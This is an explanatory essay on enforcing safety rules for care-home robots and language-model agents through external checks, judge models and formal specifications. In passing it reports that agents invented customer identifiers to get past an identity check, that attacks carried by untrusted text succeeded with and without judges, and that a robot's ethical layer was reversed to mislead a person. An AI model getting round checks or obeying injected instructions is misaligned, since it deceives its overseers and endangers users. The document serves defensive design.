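- *Time to act.* The check can respond before the harm happens, with a response that prevents it.
- *No way round.* The check is a true external guardrail, which the planner can't bypass or switch off.

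An experiment in Ray shows why a judge needs access to the source of an order. It used pairs of identical software actions, one ordered by the user and the other by untrusted text that the system had read. A judge that receives only the action can't do better than guess. The judge must also be able to use the information about the source. When given it, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, but a model with 3 billion did so in only 56.1%.

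Usable rules are hard to produce automatically. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Its output followed the grammar 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. The test did not cover safety rules, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap between correct grammar and correct meaning is a good reason not to trust a formula just because a program accepts it.

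The table applies the four conditions to rules a care home might want.

| Rule | Information needed | What an external check can do |
|---|---|---|
| No camera on in the bathroom | Robot's position, camera power | Enforce it |
| At most four doses a day for each resident | A count per resident, a reliable clock | Enforce it for doses the robot gives |
| Help a resident dress only with her consent | Whether she really agrees | Enforce a substitute, such as recorded consent |
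| Don't allow harm through inaction | Who is in danger and what would help | Nothing by veto alone, but a separate program can respond to listed emergencies |
| Treat residents alike | How the robot treats other residents | Nothing from a single run |
| Speak respectfully | Meaning and tone | Ask a judge model, or allow only approved sentences |

### Cameras and consent

The camera rule is easy to write:

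G(in(bathroom) → ¬camera_on)

The check needs only the robot's position and the state of a switch. It can cut the camera's power with a relay that none of the planner's skills can operate. The relay should act before the robot reaches the doorway, because a camera in the corridor can film through an open door. With the camera off, the robot needs another sensor to find its way.

The rule must also cover every camera, including one in the gripper. Schneider similarly warns that a ban on a program sending messages works only if the designer has found every way the program can send one.

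Consent can have an equally simple formula:

G(help_dress(resident) → consent_recorded(resident))

The consent a robot has on record may not be valid. The resident may have misunderstood the question, felt unable to refuse, or have dementia, or a visitor may have answered for her. No sensor can determine whether her consent is valid. The care home could require a nurse to talk to her and record her answer, with each entry expiring after a day. The check would then reliably enforce the home's procedure, and the nurse would remain responsible for whether the consent was valid.

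Withdrawing consent is easier to handle. The rule "do nothing further after the resident says stop" has the same form as Ray's rule that an assistant must send nothing once the user has revoked its access. The robot should accept "stop" from anyone, but it also needs a safe way to finish, because freezing with the resident's arm halfway into a sleeve could hurt her.

### Duties to act

A veto can't enforce "don't allow a resident to come to harm through inaction", because blocking an action can leave the robot doing nothing while the resident comes to harm. Two early designs for ethical robots illustrate the difference between rules a veto can enforce and rules it can't.

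Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots in the late 2000s. It compared a proposed use of lethal force with constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and withheld permission if the action would break one. A veto suited this task because holding fire was the safe default. The hard part was establishing the facts, such as whether a person was a combatant.

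In experiments published in 2014, Alan Winfield's group in Bristol tested a small robot that predicted the consequences of its possible actions and moved to stop another robot, which stood in for a person, from reaching a danger zone. It could do this when one "person" was in danger, but when there were two, it sometimes switched back and forth between them until it was too late to save either, because it kept remaking the decision. A robot with a duty to act therefore needs a rule for choosing between people and for sticking with the choice.

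*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a later version of this "ethical layer". Two humanoid robots played a game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was right. The other robot had this information and the ethical layer.

About once a second, the layer listed five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It predicted where both players would end up under each option, assuming that the "person" would continue towards the button she was approaching unless the robot pointed to one. It then scored the outcome for her:

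q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is her predicted final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 if she ends up on it (d = 0) and almost 1 if she ends up a metre away. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, the layer imposed the option with the highest score. The robot left her alone when she headed for the right button and redirected her when she headed for the wrong one.

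Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When the layer scored the robot's own outcome instead of hers, the robot went to the correct button itself and ignored her. When they put a minus sign in front of her score, the robot directed her to the wrong button. They argue that to protect people, a robot has to predict what will hurt them, and that somebody can always use that ability to cause harm. They say that making the robot verify its rules with a secure server wouldn't deter a determined designer or hacker, so the law has to deal with misuse.

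Their demonstration is convincing about people who can edit the code, but it doesn't cover a visitor who can only talk to the robot. The danger also depends on what the layer is allowed to do. If somebody reversed a check that can only veto plans, harmful plans would pass, but the planner would still have to propose them. A reversed layer that can start actions can cause harm by itself, which is a reason to give such a layer very few actions.

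In the care home, a fall sensor could trigger a small program that calls a nurse within ten seconds, whatever the planner is doing. That program can meet all four conditions, and if someone tampers with it, the worst it can do is fail to call or raise false alarms. It covers only the falls that the sensor detects, which are a small part of the general duty to prevent harm. The planner and the staff remain responsible for the rest.

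### Treating residents alike

Detecting discrimination between residents requires comparing the robot's errands. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops the theory of rules that need such comparisons.

They represent an ordinary rule as a set P of acceptable runs. If T is the set of all runs a system can produce, the system obeys the rule when every one of its runs is acceptable:

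T ⊆ P

A *hyperproperty* is instead a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it when its whole set of runs is one of them:

T ∈ H

One of their examples is a limit on a system's average response time across all runs, which can allow a slow response if the others are fast enough. A care home could similarly require that average waits for residents of different nationalities differ by no more than two minutes.

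Fairness between individuals can also be a hyperproperty. For any two runs with the same request and circumstances, the robot should behave the same way even if the residents' nationalities differ. A monitor that follows only one run cannot check this, because the run it needs for comparison may never have taken place.

The home can use a program that keeps records of all errands, compares residents' average waits and moves the resident with the longest average up the queue. This in effect treats months of work as one long run, but it detects unfairness only after some has occurred. Testers can also replay a request in simulation with only the resident's nationality changed, much as Hundt and colleagues did when they tested models for discrimination. Finally, the home can enforce a stricter rule on each run, such as making the robot pass everyone at the same distance or keeping nationality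 out of the planner's input. However, a name or accent might still reveal nationality, and identical treatment can be unfair to a deaf resident who needs the robot to approach from the front.

Adding a guardrail can make a fair system unfair. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks an ordinary rule but can break a hyperproperty, such as fairness, which depends on how runs compare with each other. Suppose the planner treats everyone alike, but the voice check rejects residents with slurred speech more often. Although each rejection is safe, stroke patients end up waiting longest. The home should therefore measure fairness with all its guardrails switched on.

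### Safe steps and safe outcomes

A series of permitted steps can still end badly, as happened when the robot packed medicine in a box and then threw the box away. Blocking a step can also lead to a bad outcome. If the check forbids handing scalding tea to a resident, the planner may put the cup on her bedside table, and she may burn herself when she picks it up.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured this gap in software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. A check blocked unsafe calls and prompted the agent to revise them. The study distinguished tasks completed within the rules, tasks completed by breaking them, and failures. Dantas and colleagues report that the check intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but that the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and within the rules, was below 5% in most settings. Agents often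 invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check, then tried others when that failed.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "very low" because it comes from one study in one domain. Both agents used fairly small open models, which might have failed many of the tasks anyway. A low safe success rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures, such as not delivering tea, from unsafe successes, such as delivering the tea but burning somebody with it.

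Other results in the survey suggest that an agent can remain useful under enforcement. Agent-C, which prevents forbidden calls while the model is writing them, raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the model produced a permitted call instead of receiving a rejection. A similar approach may help with the tea, since the planner is less likely to look for another route if the rejection comes with a permitted alternative, such as waiting for the tea to cool.

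A block also changes what happens next, so an operator can't predict a guardrail's effect from recordings made without it. Ray ran the same 389 software tasks with and without a judge. With one judge, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. With a second judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences might be due to chance, but a care home should still test the planner and the check together.

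A rule about the outcome would catch the cup on the bedside table:

G ¬(hot(tea) ∧ within_reach(tea, resident))

This covers every way of giving her the tea, including ways nobody listed. It requires more from the sensors, because the robot must estimate what she can reach. She can also walk up to a cup the robot left at a safe distance, and a check on the robot's actions can't stop her.

### How many written rules fixed checks can enforce

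In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) counted how many real policy requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They studied software agents and excluded robotics papers, so the count covers rules about bookings and records, not physical hazards such as hot drinks.

Developers can't build a fixed check for a rule that hasn't been stated. An initial review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as a ban on anything "unsafe".

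They then took three sets of specific requirements and tried to match each one with a kind of fixed check.

| Agent | Requirements enforceable by fixed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Simple methods were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. Most needed only a check of a call's arguments, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. Only five needed temporal logic or a way to track where information goes. This is encouraging for a care home with little money for specialists, although a robot has more rules that depend on the order of physical events.

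The medical figure is probably the closest to a care home's and also the least certain, because language models wrote the medical requirements. The team also counted only rules that someone had put into words. The share would probably have been lower if they had counted everything people expect of a medical assistant.

The requirements that fixed checks couldn't enforce concerned tone and manner, forbade made-up information, prescribed the order of a conversation, or needed common sense. One rule that needed common sense said not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a company could replace this with a cruder rule that stops the agent from paying compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". The new rule is enforceable, but it will frustrate customers who ask for their money back in other words.

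When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed checks removed a large class of these violations, and task completion stayed the same or improved. One likely reason is that a blocked agent received a clear error and could try something else. The effect on task completion differs sharply from the result in *The Verifier Tax*, but the two studies used different models, rules and feedback, so they don't establish how checks affect task completion in general.

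### Who writes the rules, and who may override them

Fixed rules are predictable and can't be changed by persuasion, which matters most when a mistake could injure somebody. Hong and colleagues add that common sense is often disputed. One benchmark they reviewed treats an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too literally, but they argue that literal obedience may be better when somebody is updating a medical record. Another benchmark counted refusing as the correct answer to one question and replying as the correct answer to an almost identical one.

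*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) deals with ethical requirements that call for judgement. It argues that these requirements differ between places and can change quickly, so no single robot can suit everyone. Ramanayake and Nallur's method adjusts the robot's "character" to its setting. They tried it in a simulated home for an elderly resident and asked ethicists to look for shortcomings. A simulation can test whether such tuning changes what the robot does, but not whether residents would accept the result.

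The bathroom rule shows why both sides have a point. A robot that never enters an occupied bathroom protects privacy until a resident falls there and calls for help. The home could add an exception:

G((occupied(bathroom) ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬goto(bathroom))

With this exception, anyone who can set off the alarm can send the robot in. The camera rule can still apply, so the robot would intrude during a false alarm but would not film. The exception only covers emergencies the household has foreseen, so in others the robot needs a person who can decide quickly.

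Authority over the rules could depend on who bears the risk. The manufacturer should set limits on force and speed, and nobody in the home should be able to loosen them. The home can set rules on medicines and rooms. Each resident should be able to add her own restrictions, such as no visits before nine. A nurse might use her tablet to allow an exception for one action, lasting a few minutes and logged under her name. The planner should have no authority over the rules, because anyone who could steer its output would gain the same authority.

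Whoever writes the rules will make mistakes, and *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring software agents, could help find some of them. A language model tries either to prove that a policy always has a stated property or to find a sequence of permitted actions that violates it. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies each proof, so an incorrect one is rejected. The method only tests properties that someone has thought to state. If staff at the home checked whether any permitted sequence leaves hot tea within a resident's reach, they might find that the rules allow the robot to put it on the bedside table.

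Such analysis works best with simple rules. Ray proves that for some very expressive rule languages, no program can always determine whether a set of rules forbids anything. A limit such as four doses a day doesn't cause this problem.

No proof can determine whose wishes should prevail. Suppose the resident in room 4 is steady, competent and has drunk her tea very hot for sixty years. The home's rule protects her from a burn by overruling a choice she could make herself with a kettle. It seems right to let her waive the rule if a nurse confirms the waiver and it covers only her own cup, since she bears nearly all the risk. She shouldn't be able to waive the 0.5 m rule, because that rule protects everyone else in the corridor.
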